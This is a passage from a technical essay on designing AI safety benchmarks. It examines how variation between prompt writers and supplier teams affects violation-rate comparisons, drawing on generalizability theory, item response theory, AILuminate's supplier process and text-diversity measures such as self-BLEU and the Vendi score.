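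Anand used the theory to study judges, and the same algebra applies to writers. With a single judge, adding items cannot raise the coefficient above a certain ceiling, because the interaction between systems and judges remains. In an analysis of 350,000 judgments, the ceiling for the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench was 0.60 when the judge could have come from a mixed panel of nine, and 0.80 when only the six current judges were considered. The size of the interaction therefore depends on who might have done the judging, and it also depends on the task. When judges chose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one separately, the interaction nearly vanished and the ceiling rose to 0.99. The interaction between systems and writers might be just as sensitive to how an organiser defines the writing task.

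The coefficient has a weakness as a measure of test quality, because it depends on which systems the evaluator includes. If systems and interactions both have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each writer supplies plenty of items, four writers are enough for a coefficient of 0.8. If the interactions stay the same but the systems' standard deviation is only 2.5 points, the systems are harder to tell apart, and the same coefficient requires 16 writers.

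The spread of systems is also hard to estimate from only a few of them, which is one reason the interval around the coefficient in *Safety Under Scaffolding* is very wide. Anand had 42 systems, and the interval for V(system) was still wider than the estimate. The smallest difference the test could detect, which doesn't depend on V(system), was accurate to within about 7%. Organisers should therefore plan around the standard error of a difference and treat the coefficient as secondary.

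### Why a few writers can't reveal the variance

The planning step is only as good as the pilot's estimates, which can be very imprecise. In Kishore's example, which uses simulated scores, the estimated variance between three judging models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

The same would happen with writers. Suppose the severity of three writers has a standard deviation of 5 points, and each has written enough items to make other noise negligible. The 95% interval for the standard deviation in the wider population of writers runs from 2.6 to 31 points. With thirty writers, it runs from 4.0 to 6.7 points.

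Testing more systems helps to estimate the interaction between writer and system, because each new system provides another set of score differences between writers. Ten systems tested on three writers' items could therefore give a fair idea of how large these interactions usually are. A comparison of any two of the systems would be no more precise, because it would still depend on only three writers.

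### Modelling the difficulty of each item

Item response theory, another method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each item along with the ability of each test-taker. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a system responds safely to an item is:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

θ is the system's underlying safety, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates safer systems from less safe ones. A system whose θ equals b has an even chance of responding safely.

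Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. The model can separate systems that ordinary scores barely distinguish. On 1,000 items from Anthropic's red-teaming data, 67 of 77 systems responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. That extra detail rests on very few items, since safety scores of 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to 43 unsafe responses and one. If most of the 43 came from one or two people's attacks, the difference in θ would reflect those people's particular skills rather than a general difference in safety.

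The model used by Spagliardi and colleagues has no term for the writer. An evaluator could add one by splitting each item's difficulty into the writer's severity and the item's deviation from it. Many-facet Rasch measurement, which Kishore describes as a companion to generalizability theory, similarly estimates each rater's severity and adjusts the scores for it. A further term for each writer-system pair would capture the interaction between writer and system.

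Item response theory also shows a problem with measuring interaction in percentage points. Suppose system A has a θ of 4 and system B a θ of 2, with a equal to 1. On items with a difficulty of 0, A violates 1.8% of the time and B 11.9%. If another writer's items are harder by 1 for both systems, the rates rise to 4.7% and 26.9%. The gap between A and B grows from 10 to 22 points, which looks like an interaction even though the difficulty rose equally for both systems.

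The severity of a writer's items cancels exactly in a comparison between systems only when it adds the same number of percentage points to every system's violation rate, which is unlikely when some rates are close to zero. Otherwise, the uneven effect counts as an interaction between writer and system in an analysis of percentage points. Evaluators can avoid this problem by analysing the odds of a violation instead of the rate. A reversal in the order of two systems is an interaction on either scale, so it is stronger evidence of one than a change in the size of the gap between them.

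The method's main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. For each benchmark, Spagliardi and colleagues had results from 29 to 82 models on 100 to 11,435 items. Someone comparing a few systems would do better with clustered standard errors.

### A random sample or a fixed panel

Calculations that include V(writer) or V(interaction) as error treat the writers as a random sample of the people who might have written the test. An evaluator can instead treat them as a fixed panel and draw conclusions only about their items. With three writers, 1,000 items from each and the standard deviations used above, the margin of error for a difference between two systems is at least ±8 points if the writers are treated as a sample and ±1.5 points if they are treated as a fixed panel.

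A fixed panel is reasonable when a developer reruns the same prompts on each new version of a model to check whether anything has become worse. The developer is interested in those specific prompts, so an interaction with one writer is a finding to investigate. In Kishore's example, treating the three judging models as fixed raised the reliability coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98. Kishore accepts the higher figure only if the researcher limits the claim to the judgments of those three models.

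Most published safety scores are used to support a broader claim. A reader who learns that one system is safer than another expects this to hold for requests that nobody on the panel thought of. Treating the writers as fixed when making that claim repeats the mistake that Clark described.

Writers are usually not a random sample, however, because organisers hire whoever is available. The results therefore extend at best to similar people working from the same instructions. People who write as a team should count as one writer, as in a held-out-writer split. Only a few language models are good enough to write a test, and many were trained on overlapping data, so it would be better to treat them as a fixed panel and report the results for each one separately. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for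 fixed choices such as the scoring method. Averaging over more items doesn't reduce the effect of these choices, so researchers should either vary them or report how much the result depends on them.

Neither treatment accounts for habits that all the writers share. Kishore simulated such a flaw by making every judging model favour longer answers. The reliability calculations counted this preference as real quality, and only a comparison with human ratings revealed it. Similarly, if nobody on a panel thinks of a certain kind of request, the omission won't increase the estimated variance between writers.

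### The missing estimate

No one appears to have published an estimate of the variance between writers or the model-by-writer interaction for a safety test, so the ρ of 0.05 and the 5-point interaction used here are illustrative.

Estimates for raters are easier to find than estimates for writers. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, some practitioners rated the test items more severely than others, and these differences accounted for 27–33% of the variance in the ratings. This figure can't be used to estimate the writers' share, because it measures variation in people's opinions of the items, not in how systems respond to them.

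Outside AI safety, *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* compared exam questions written by people with questions written by AI. The AI's questions were much easier for candidates but about equally good at separating strong ones from weak ones. The two sources clearly differed in severity, but comparing only two sources can't show how much writers vary in general.

Within safety research, the simulations by Feffer and colleagues can't fill the gap, because a single model wrote all the attacks in each experiment.

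At least two public datasets could provide a first estimate. One is CrowS-Pairs, which tests for social bias with 1,508 pairs of sentences. According to the *Dataset Card for CrowS-Pairs*, each pair carries an anonymous code for its writer. Every model is tested on the same pairs, so an evaluator could estimate severity and interaction by running a range of models and grouping the results by writer. The published scoring code, in the *crows pairs* repository, supports only BERT and two similar models, so the evaluator would need to write a new scorer for current chatbots.

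The other is Anthropic's red-teaming data, which Ganguli and colleagues released with a numbered code for each worker, the type and size of the model attacked, and a harmlessness score for each conversation. Their check for differences between workers must have produced an estimate of the variance, but they didn't publish it. Anyone could calculate it from the released data and add a term for each combination of worker and model.

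The result would be limited because nearly half the attacks targeted a single model, and even the 50 most active workers would average only about 30 attempts against each of the other 11 models. The models also date from 2021 and 2022, and the attacks were tailored to them. Still, an approximate figure from real red-teamers would be better for planning a test than an assumed one, and it would require no new data.

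## Commissioning items from several independent teams

An organiser planning a new test can build in a comparison of writers. The psychologist Lee Cronbach proposed such an experiment for educational tests in 1971. Two equally competent teams work separately from the same written specification, each team builds a complete test, and the same people take both. If the specification fully settles what belongs in the test, each person should get the same score on both, apart from error due to the limited number of questions. A larger difference means the specification left something important to the writers.

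### Fifteen teams and five questions

Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, ran a much larger version of this experiment in psychology. They recruited 15 teams to design short online studies of the questions behind five unpublished findings, with up to 13 teams on each question. The teams couldn't see one another's work, and the organisers didn't tell them which way the original results had gone. Including the originals, this produced 64 sets of study materials.

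Two rounds of the experiment had about 7,500 participants each. The organisers randomly gave each participant one team's version of each study, so differences between teams' results are unlikely to come from differences between participants. The table shows the average effect across teams. For the first four questions, the effect is in standard deviations, and a positive number agrees with the original finding. The last column shows how much of the variation between teams' results chance would explain.

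| Question | Average effect, round 1 | Average effect, round 2 | Variation due to chance, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do extreme opening offers make negotiators less trusted? | 1.04 | 0.60 | 2% |
| Do people admire someone who keeps working without needing the money? | 0.33 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Do people say they have automatic prejudices? | 0.07 | −0.07 | 1% |
| Is doping worse if the sport bans it than if the law does? | 0.07 | 0.03 | 12% |
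| Are people who judge by moral rules happier? | 0.06 (correlation) | 0.03 (correlation) | 24% |

For four of the five questions in the first round and three in the second, at least two teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even the narrowest range of results for any question was −0.37 to +0.26.

Yet each set of materials gave much the same result when the researchers used it again, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two rounds. All five original findings also held up when the researchers reused the original materials and combined the rounds, but three had no real support across all the teams' designs. Repeating a test with the same items can therefore make a result look reliable when it depends on one team's choices.

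The question about prejudice shows how this can happen. The original questionnaire asked people whether they "sometimes" had prejudiced feelings that they couldn't prevent, and most agreed. Landy and colleagues suspect that the word "sometimes" and the suggestion that such feelings are involuntary made it easier to say yes. Other teams asked in other ways and, on average, found no such tendency.

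### Why the results differed

Landy and colleagues tested whether the results differed because some teams were better at designing studies. They estimated how much of the variation in results depended on the team and how much on the question. The question accounted for about 40%. The estimate for the team was −0.13, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.09. A negative value means that results varied more within a team, across questions, than between teams, so knowing the team didn't help to predict the result.

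Most of what remains must come from the choices each team made for each question, such as the scenario, the wording and how participants would answer. Teams almost always produced only one set of materials per question, so we can't tell from the study whether a team would have made similar choices a second time.

If safety tests work the same way, an organiser needs several teams on each topic rather than one reliable supplier. A team whose fraud prompts give typical results could still write unusual prompts about privacy.

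The size of the disagreement may not carry over to safety tests. Landy and colleagues' teams also chose how to measure the outcome, which is like letting each team in a safety test supply its own scorer. A shared scorer should reduce the variation. But the organisers recruited teams through their own professional networks and limited them to studies of five minutes or less, which probably made the materials more alike. The study's five questions are also too few to show how often independent teams disagree in general.

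### Writers who expect a result

Writers may also produce items that favour the result they expect. In a 2012 experiment, Brent Strickland and Aysu Suben gave student experimenters one of two hypotheses about whether people think groups, such as companies, can have conscious feelings. The students wrote sentences to test their hypothesis, and online participants rated how natural the sentences sounded. The ratings tended to favour the hypothesis the students had been given, even though the students had no contact with the participants.

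Established researchers may do something similar without being instructed to. Landy and colleagues cite an argument that psychologists who think moral judgment is based on intuition tend to use simple, emotional scenarios, while those who think it is based on reasoning tend to use complicated dilemmas. Each group's materials then favour its own theory.

The organiser of a safety evaluation can reduce this risk by not telling writers which systems the test will cover or how those systems did on earlier tests. A team that has heard a chatbot is weak on medical advice might work harder on its medical prompts. The organiser can easily withhold this information from writers of a fixed prompt set, but cannot withhold it from red-teamers who adapt to a system's responses.

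### How AILuminate chose its suppliers

With three suppliers, AILuminate is one of the closest existing approximations to this design. According to Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons considered more than 25 organisations that had applied or been in direct contact with it, and invited six to submit full proposals and attend interviews. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals on the organisation's strength and communication, the proposal itself, previous work, method and cost, while a seventh managed the process. MLCommons chose three organisations after second interviews.

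None of these criteria concerns how much the three suppliers differed from one another, though they are sensible for choosing a single good one. MLCommons did recognise that writers can favour their own vocabulary and interests, and included this in its list of ways a benchmark can fail. One remedy on the list was to record writers' demographics and take more prompts from under-represented groups, but MLCommons marked this remedy as not adopted.

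The balance of topics is a strength because it lets the suppliers be compared on the same topics. If the suppliers contributed equally, each would have written about 333 of the official set's 1,000 prompts for each hazard, or about 167 per type of user.

Suppliers had to declare any use of a language model and label each prompt with the type of user, the original language and the source of the text or translation. For prompts built from a template, they also had to supply the template and an explanation. Labels for features such as grammatical person, ambiguity and rhetorical style were optional. Ghosh and colleagues don't list a code for the individual writer, so the required labels could be used to compare suppliers but not the writers within each one.

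MLCommons also plotted the prompts by supplier. It used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then placed prompts with similar meanings close together on a two-dimensional map. An algorithm divided the map into 13 clusters, which GPT-4 labelled by subject. Such a map can reveal a subject that one supplier neglected, but not whether one supplier's prompts are harder for systems, because it contains no responses.

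That would require violation rates by supplier, which MLCommons hasn't published. It reports an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. Ghosh and colleagues mention grades by type of user and by jailbreaking technique as possible improvements, but not grades by supplier. The calculation should be simple, because MLCommons already has the prompts and the responses. For a system with a 5% violation rate, 4,000 prompts per supplier would give a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points.

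### A hidden test from familiar writers

AILuminate has a practice set for developers and a hidden official set for grading, each with 12,000 prompts drawn at random from the same pool. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that the split was possible because suppliers provided more than twice as many prompts as one test needed.

The random draw makes the two sets equally difficult, apart from chance. If a system does much better on the practice set, its developer has probably tuned it to those prompts. But because the same suppliers wrote both sets, a system that has learned their habits from the practice prompts would do equally well on both. The split is therefore like the random splits that Geva and colleagues compared with held-out-writer splits.

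MLCommons also licenses its practice prompts on terms that forbid training on them, and its contracts bar suppliers from licensing the same data to anyone else. It keeps reserve prompts and plans to add new ones periodically, checking whether systems perform differently on old and new items. These steps limit leaks of particular prompts. Comparing old and new items would test whether systems are familiar with the suppliers' style of writing only if someone else wrote the new prompts.

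Later versions have mostly widened the benchmark's scope. MLCommons added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* now lists safety tests in English, French and Chinese, jailbreak tests that include images, and 109 benchmarked models. None of these additions breaks down the results by supplier.

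### Two teams write about hate in Hindi

The Hindi prompts come closer to Cronbach's experiment, because two teams covered the same hazards. Tattle Civic Tech's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) compares the organisation's own prompts with a sample from another supplier. Tattle found that the other supplier's hate prompts were translations from American English. Several concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India. Tattle's own hate prompts most often targeted people for their religion, gender, sexuality or caste. The other supplier's prompts on sex-related crimes were more relevant, but their language was formal and they omitted many Indian settings and family relationships.

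Tattle was judging a competitor's work, and it compared the content of the prompts, not systems' responses to them. Still, the difference in which groups the prompts target is too basic to be a matter of taste. A system could refuse every prompt about groups often targeted in America and still produce abuse about caste.

Some of the differences came from the specification. Tattle said that MLCommons' definitions left "significant latitude for interpretation", and it adopted a United Nations definition of hate speech. Its experts also disagreed with the rule that factual responses about sex-related crimes are acceptable. Indian law prohibits identifying the victim of such a crime or revealing the sex of a fetus, so Tattle included prompts that request those facts. If a second team had followed the original rule, its prompts would have measured something different under the same heading.

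Tattle also had a slant, which its report describes as a feminist standpoint that came from the group's earlier work and its members' expertise. The report notes that an overwhelming number of prompts concerned prejudice against minorities. Only 14 of about 1,000 hate prompts mainly targeted men. The experts wrote fewer than half of the roughly 2,000 prompts in full. Tattle's staff produced most of the others by expanding templates and turning stereotypes from the workshops into prompts.

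The two teams were not fully independent, because MLCommons gave Tattle the other supplier's sample. Seeing it may have encouraged Tattle to write deliberately different prompts, which would make the contrast larger than it would be between teams working separately.

### A design for a safety test

A multi-team test needs one specification that defines the hazards, the types of user, the language and the form of each item. The organiser should first have two teams try it on a few dozen items, then clarify any rule they interpret differently. Parmar and colleagues found that writers tend to copy the patterns in examples, so the organiser could give each team different sample prompts or none.

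After the trial, teams shouldn't see one another's items or share writers. If they use language models, they should use different ones. Toloka's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons* describes how the company produced AILuminate prompts in six weeks by generating them automatically and having experts check them. Two companies that used the same model this way would not be fully independent, even if they had separate contracts.

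Teams' topics must overlap, but a team doesn't need to cover every topic. If three teams each write items for all 12 of AILuminate's hazards, there are 36 assignments. Nine teams can split the same 36 assignments by taking four hazards each, which still puts three teams on every hazard. In the arrangement below, each row covers three different hazards, and every pair of teams shares exactly one hazard.

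| Hazards | Teams on the first | Teams on the second | Teams on the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A, B, C | D, E, F | G, H, I |
| 4–6 | A, D, G | B, E, H | C, F, I |
| 7–9 | A, E, I | B, F, G | C, D, H |
| 10–12 | A, F, H | B, D, I | C, E, G |

With the same total number of items, nine teams will give a more reliable overall score than three if teams have habits that affect all their topics. If their choices are specific to each topic, as in Landy and colleagues' study, the overall score will be about equally reliable with three teams or nine. A score for a single hazard still depends on only three teams, and the formula for the uncertainty of a comparison shows whether that is enough.

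One scorer should then judge all the responses without knowing which team wrote each item. Landy and colleagues recommend that future projects use a shared outcome measure, because their teams used different measures and the raw results could not be compared directly. The organiser should publish violation rates for every combination of system, team and hazard, along with the number of items. Readers could then see whether a system's lead holds across teams or comes from only one team's items.

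Finally, the organiser should keep one team out of the practice set. If team I writes only for the official test, developers will have no published items from that team to tune their systems to. The organiser can then compare each system's results on team I's items with its results on the other two teams' items for the same four hazards. Systems that predate the practice set can serve as a reference for differences in difficulty. A different team should take this role in the next edition, because one team can't represent all unfamiliar writers.

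### Cost, quality and expertise

Nine teams need nine contracts, briefings and quality checks, even if they write no more items than three would. Working with harmful material is also hard on people. Tattle's experts found the workshops draining, and Tattle paid for psychological support. Landy and colleagues admit that their approach is inefficient, since the same money could have produced initial evidence on far more questions. They suggest saving the approach for important findings that one method already supports. By the same reasoning, a multi-team test makes more sense for a benchmark that influences purchases or releases than for an early research prototype.

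A small organiser could start with two teams and one hazard. If each team wrote 300 items and a system's violation rate was around 10%, the margin of error for the difference in violation rates between the two sets would be about 5 percentage points. The comparison would reveal a large disagreement at modest cost, but two teams are too few to show how much teams usually differ.

Using more teams also makes uneven quality more likely. In Landy and colleagues' project, outside experts rated how informative each set of materials was, and higher-rated sets tended to support the original findings more strongly (a correlation of 0.31). But the conclusions changed little when the researchers dropped the 18 sets rated below 5 out of 10. Low-quality materials therefore don't explain most of the disagreement, and stricter quality control probably wouldn't remove it.

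Quality checks are still necessary, because a harmless prompt in a set of harmful ones distorts the violation rate. For AILuminate, 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism across four languages, or at most 750 checks. In a multi-team test, reviewers should work without knowing who wrote the items, and the organiser should set the rules for removing items before testing any system. Otherwise the organiser may be tempted to discard items from a team with odd results, even though that team may have found something new.

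The hardest compromise is over specialist knowledge, because a specification strict enough to make teams comparable may prevent experts from using what they know. Tattle's experts found it more natural to think as victims or perpetrators than as MLCommons' types of user, and Tattle warns that overly strict guidelines can stifle creativity. The experts produced some of their most distinctive material, on local forms of caste-based sexual violence, only after long discussion. For subjects such as biological weapons, there may also be too few qualified people to form three separate teams.

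An organiser could have each team write three quarters of its items to a common specification and the rest on anything it considers important within the hazard. The common items would allow comparisons between teams, while the others would show what the specification missed. The two parts should be scored separately, because results on the free items could differ between teams that chose different subjects. If only one qualified team exists, the organiser can still use its items but should state that the score for that hazard depends on a single team.

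## Measuring the variety of a set of items

Before paying for more writers, an organiser may want to know how varied the existing items are. Several measures estimate this from the text alone, but the results are easy to misread because "diverse" has several meanings. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as diverse. Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit justification of the need for diverse data. Some creators meant varied content and others meant varied contributors. Some assumed that a larger dataset must be more diverse.

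### Repeated words and phrases

The simplest measure is the type-token ratio:

type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words

The ratio of distinct words to total words measures how varied the vocabulary is, not how varied the requests are. "How do I pick a lock?" and "How do I pick a pocket?" ask about different crimes, but together they have only seven distinct words out of 12, a ratio of 0.58. "How do I pick a lock?" and "What opens a door without its key?" ask for much the same thing, but have 12 distinct words out of 13, a ratio of 0.92. A writer can therefore raise the ratio by putting new names or rare synonyms into an old prompt.

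Longer texts tend to have lower ratios because common words recur. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared news articles with summaries by people and language models and found that all measures of this type correlated strongly with length. One team's long role-play prompts could therefore look more repetitive than another team's short questions. Averaging the ratio over blocks of equal length reduces the problem.

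Self-BLEU detects repeated phrases. It uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many sequences of one to four words two texts share:

self-BLEU = average BLEU score over all pairs of items

A high value means the set is repetitive. The lock and pocket prompts share 5/6 of their single words, 4/5 of their two-word sequences, 3/4 of their three-word sequences and 2/3 of their four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these shares and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.76. The lock and door prompts share no two-word sequences, so they score 0 despite their similar meaning.

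Self-BLEU is good at finding templates and stock phrases, and it depends much less on length. But paraphrasing every prompt would lower self-BLEU without adding any new requests. It also barely differs between sets when their texts share few phrases. In the news data, it was 0.003 or less for seven of the nine sources. Neither self-BLEU nor the type-token ratio uses embeddings.

### Distances between meanings

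Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts, like those behind AILuminate's map of prompts. Cosine similarity compares two lists and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, d, and averaging over all pairs of n items gives a common measure of variety:

mean distance = 2 / [n × (n − 1)] × Σ d(i, j)

A good embedding should place the lock and door prompts close together. But the mean distance doesn't show how evenly the items cover the space between the extremes. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) illustrates this with 16 points in a square. Their mean distance is 0.91 when four identical points are in each corner, but 0.71 when the points are spread over the square. A writer could raise the mean distance by submitting copies of a few very different prompts.

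Text length and the choice of embedding can both change the measured variety considerably. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 long Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. The table shows average cosine similarities, so higher numbers mean less apparent variety.

| Embedding model | Random pairs of comments | The same comments, cut to 10–150 words |
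|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | Rises from 0.904 to 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.520 | Rises from 0.452 to 0.612 |
| MPNet | 0.111 | Stays between 0.125 and 0.151, with no clear trend |

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes this effect more to changes of subject within a text than to length alone. A prompt that puts a harmful request inside a long cover story contains such a change, so a set of these prompts might look repetitive even if every request is different.

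An organiser can check whether item length explains a gap in variety between two teams by replacing each item with a random item of the same length from the combined pool. If the gap persists, length probably explains it. Liu and Shu did this and reproduced 81% of an apparent difference in how conservative and liberal comments had changed after 2022. They recommend comparing texts of similar length and averaging the results.

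### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure of how many completely different items a set is worth. The calculation starts with a matrix, K, that contains the similarity of every item to every other, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for identical ones. Dividing K by the number of items and finding the eigenvalues (λ) of the result gives a set of numbers that add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

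Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

For two pairs of duplicates, K/4 is:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each pair produces one eigenvalue of 0.5, and the other two eigenvalues are zero. The entropy is −(0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5), or log 2, so the score is 2. The next table gives the results for other sets of four.

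| Four items | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |
| Two unrelated pairs, with a similarity of 0.5 within each pair | 0.375, 0.375, 0.125, 0.125 | 3.5 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Three copies and one unrelated item | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1.8 |
| Four copies | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The score is only as reliable as the similarities used to compute it, and these depend on the embedding model. If every pair among four comments had the average similarity that Liu and Shu found for random pairs, the set would score 3.9 with MPNet, 2.9 with BGE and 1.3 with DeBERTa. Text length also affects the score, because it affects the embeddings. The score can't exceed the number of items, so comparisons require samples of equal size.

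Gibberish and off-topic prompts raise the Vendi score because they resemble nothing else in the set. Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality. For a safety test, that means removing unsuitable items before calculating the score.

No existing measure is fully reliable. Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that the Vendi score can fall slightly when one item moves further from the others. They propose three basic requirements, one of which is that the score should always rise when the distances between items increase. None of the measures they reviewed meets all three. They construct two that do, but these take too long to calculate.

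In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The sets differed in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics were. Graph Entropy came closest to ranking the sets correctly, with an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Su and colleagues advise against the mean distance, whose results also varied with the embedding model. An embedding designed to capture style could not detect variety in meaning.

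Organisers can run a similar check on their own material. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) suggests testing measures on datasets known to differ in variety. An organiser could compare 1,000 unrelated prompts with 100 prompts in ten paraphrases each, and reject any measure that doesn't give the first set a clearly higher score. Reading a sample also helps. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) found that people judged variety of content much better than the automatic measures of the time. It also found that adjusting how randomly a language model chooses its words mostly changes the form of its texts, not the meaning. Organisers who use a model to write items are therefore unlikely to get new kinds of request by changing that setting.

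### Varied items and separate writers

A varied set of items does not need many writers, and many writers do not guarantee a varied set.

| Four prompts | Writers | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| One person asks about fraud, weapons, stalking and defamation | 1 | Close to 4 |
| Four people each ask how to pick a lock | 4 | Close to 1 |

The person who writes about four topics may use the same kind of pretext for all of them. If that pretext works well on system A, A will look worse on every topic. The four lock-picking prompts would help show how writers differ, but would provide no information about fraud or weapons. Organisers should therefore report the effective number of writers as well as a measure of variety. When Xu and colleagues used chrF@K to select each model's least similar texts, two of the three models kept most of their advantage as writers.

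Embeddings can still reveal gaps in coverage. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) mapped prompts from several safety benchmarks and found six clusters of harms, which the benchmarks covered to different degrees.

*Intent Laundering* reports that AdvBench and HarmBench use openly alarming wording and contain many near-duplicates. Both problems can make systems look safer than they are. Near-duplicates also make a score look more precise than it is, so an evaluator who keeps them should treat each cluster of near-duplicates as one group when calculating the margin of error.

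### Recognising the writer

A classifier can test whether writers have recognisable styles. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify the writers of questions. The same approach would work for safety prompts, as long as the organiser compares writers within each topic so that the classifier can't identify them by subject alone.

Suppose five people each wrote 200 prompts about fraud. The organiser divides the 1,000 prompts into five parts, trains a classifier on four of them, and uses it to predict who wrote each prompt in the fifth. The organiser repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. Variants of a prompt must stay in the same part, because otherwise the classifier could identify the writer by matching the prompt to a variant it was trained on, rather than by style.

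Guessing would be right 20% of the time. To see how much the result could vary by chance, the organiser can shuffle the writers' names and repeat the process many times. With 1,000 prompts, most of the shuffled results should fall between about 17% and 23%, so an accuracy of 45% would be clear evidence that the writers are recognisable. If some writers contributed more prompts than others, the accuracy from always naming the most prolific writer is a better baseline than 20%.

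The classifier might still rely on subject matter, because one writer may prefer to write about insurance fraud and another about phishing. Removing nouns or using a style embedding would make this less likely. A second classifier given only prompt length would show how much of the accuracy comes from length.

High classifier accuracy shows that the writers differ in some way, but not whether the differences affect how systems respond, so the test isn't necessarily flawed. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because five people who all copied the sample prompts would be hard to tell apart and would still produce a narrow test. The check is most useful for deciding where to look further. If a classifier can easily tell suppliers apart, it is worth comparing violation rates by supplier and running a held-out-writer split. For AILuminate, the check would complement the plot of prompts by supplier,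 which shows differences in meaning but could miss differences in style.

### Whether varied sets give more stable results

Varied wording helps evaluators find more failures, even when it barely changes the average score. Zhou and colleagues counted the requests that got an unsafe response in at least one of five wordings. Testing a single wording caught about 53% of these requests on average, and testing three caught about 85%. Repeating the original wording five times revealed no additional failures in the two models tested this way. These results don't show whether a test's ranking of systems is stable.

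The evidence on rankings comes from tests of ability. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) used results from 66 models on four benchmarks. It compared varied subsets, in which no two prompts had very similar embeddings, with random subsets of the same size. The table shows how well each kind of subset reproduced the full benchmark's ranking and scores.

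| Benchmark | Prompts kept | Rank correlation, varied | Rank correlation, random | Average score error, varied (points) | Average score error, random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
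| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

The varied subsets matched the full benchmark's rankings no better than random subsets did, and matched its scores less well. However, this comparison favours random selection, because a random subset has roughly the same mix of subjects as the full benchmark, including any imbalance. A varied subset partly corrects that imbalance, which moves its results away from the full benchmark's. Agreement with the full benchmark doesn't show which kind of subset would better predict results on items by new writers.

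Kjorvezir and colleagues also found that prompts with similar embeddings were not interchangeable. Models' results on such pairs agreed about as often as on other pairs of the same category and difficulty. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) found that similar prompts led to similar performance on only one of four benchmarks, a test of summarising news. When the researchers built a subset of Adversarial NLI by repeatedly adding the prompt least like those already chosen, every model scored about 50% on the first 400. Models' scores on random subsets were much closer to their scores on the full benchmark. Choosing the most unusual items can therefore change a test's difficulty as well as its variety.

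*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures how much items overlap in their text and, separately, how similarly they rank models, because each measure can detect repetition that the other misses. An organiser with results from enough systems could measure both for safety items.

Greater variety can make a ranking less stable. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) examined 18 benchmarks that combine several tasks. The more the model rankings differed from task to task, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking. The paper uses "diversity" to mean these differences in ranking, not variety in the text. The result still shows why stability is a poor goal on its own, since a benchmark made of one task copied many times would be perfectly stable.

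None of these ranking studies used safety prompts, so the link between varied items and stable safety rankings appears to be untested. An organiser with a large pool of prompts could test it by drawing varied and repetitive subsets of equal size, with the same mix of hazards, and running a few dozen systems on each. The organiser should compare the resulting rankings with one based on items by writers outside the pool, because the full pool lacks whatever its own writers overlooked.
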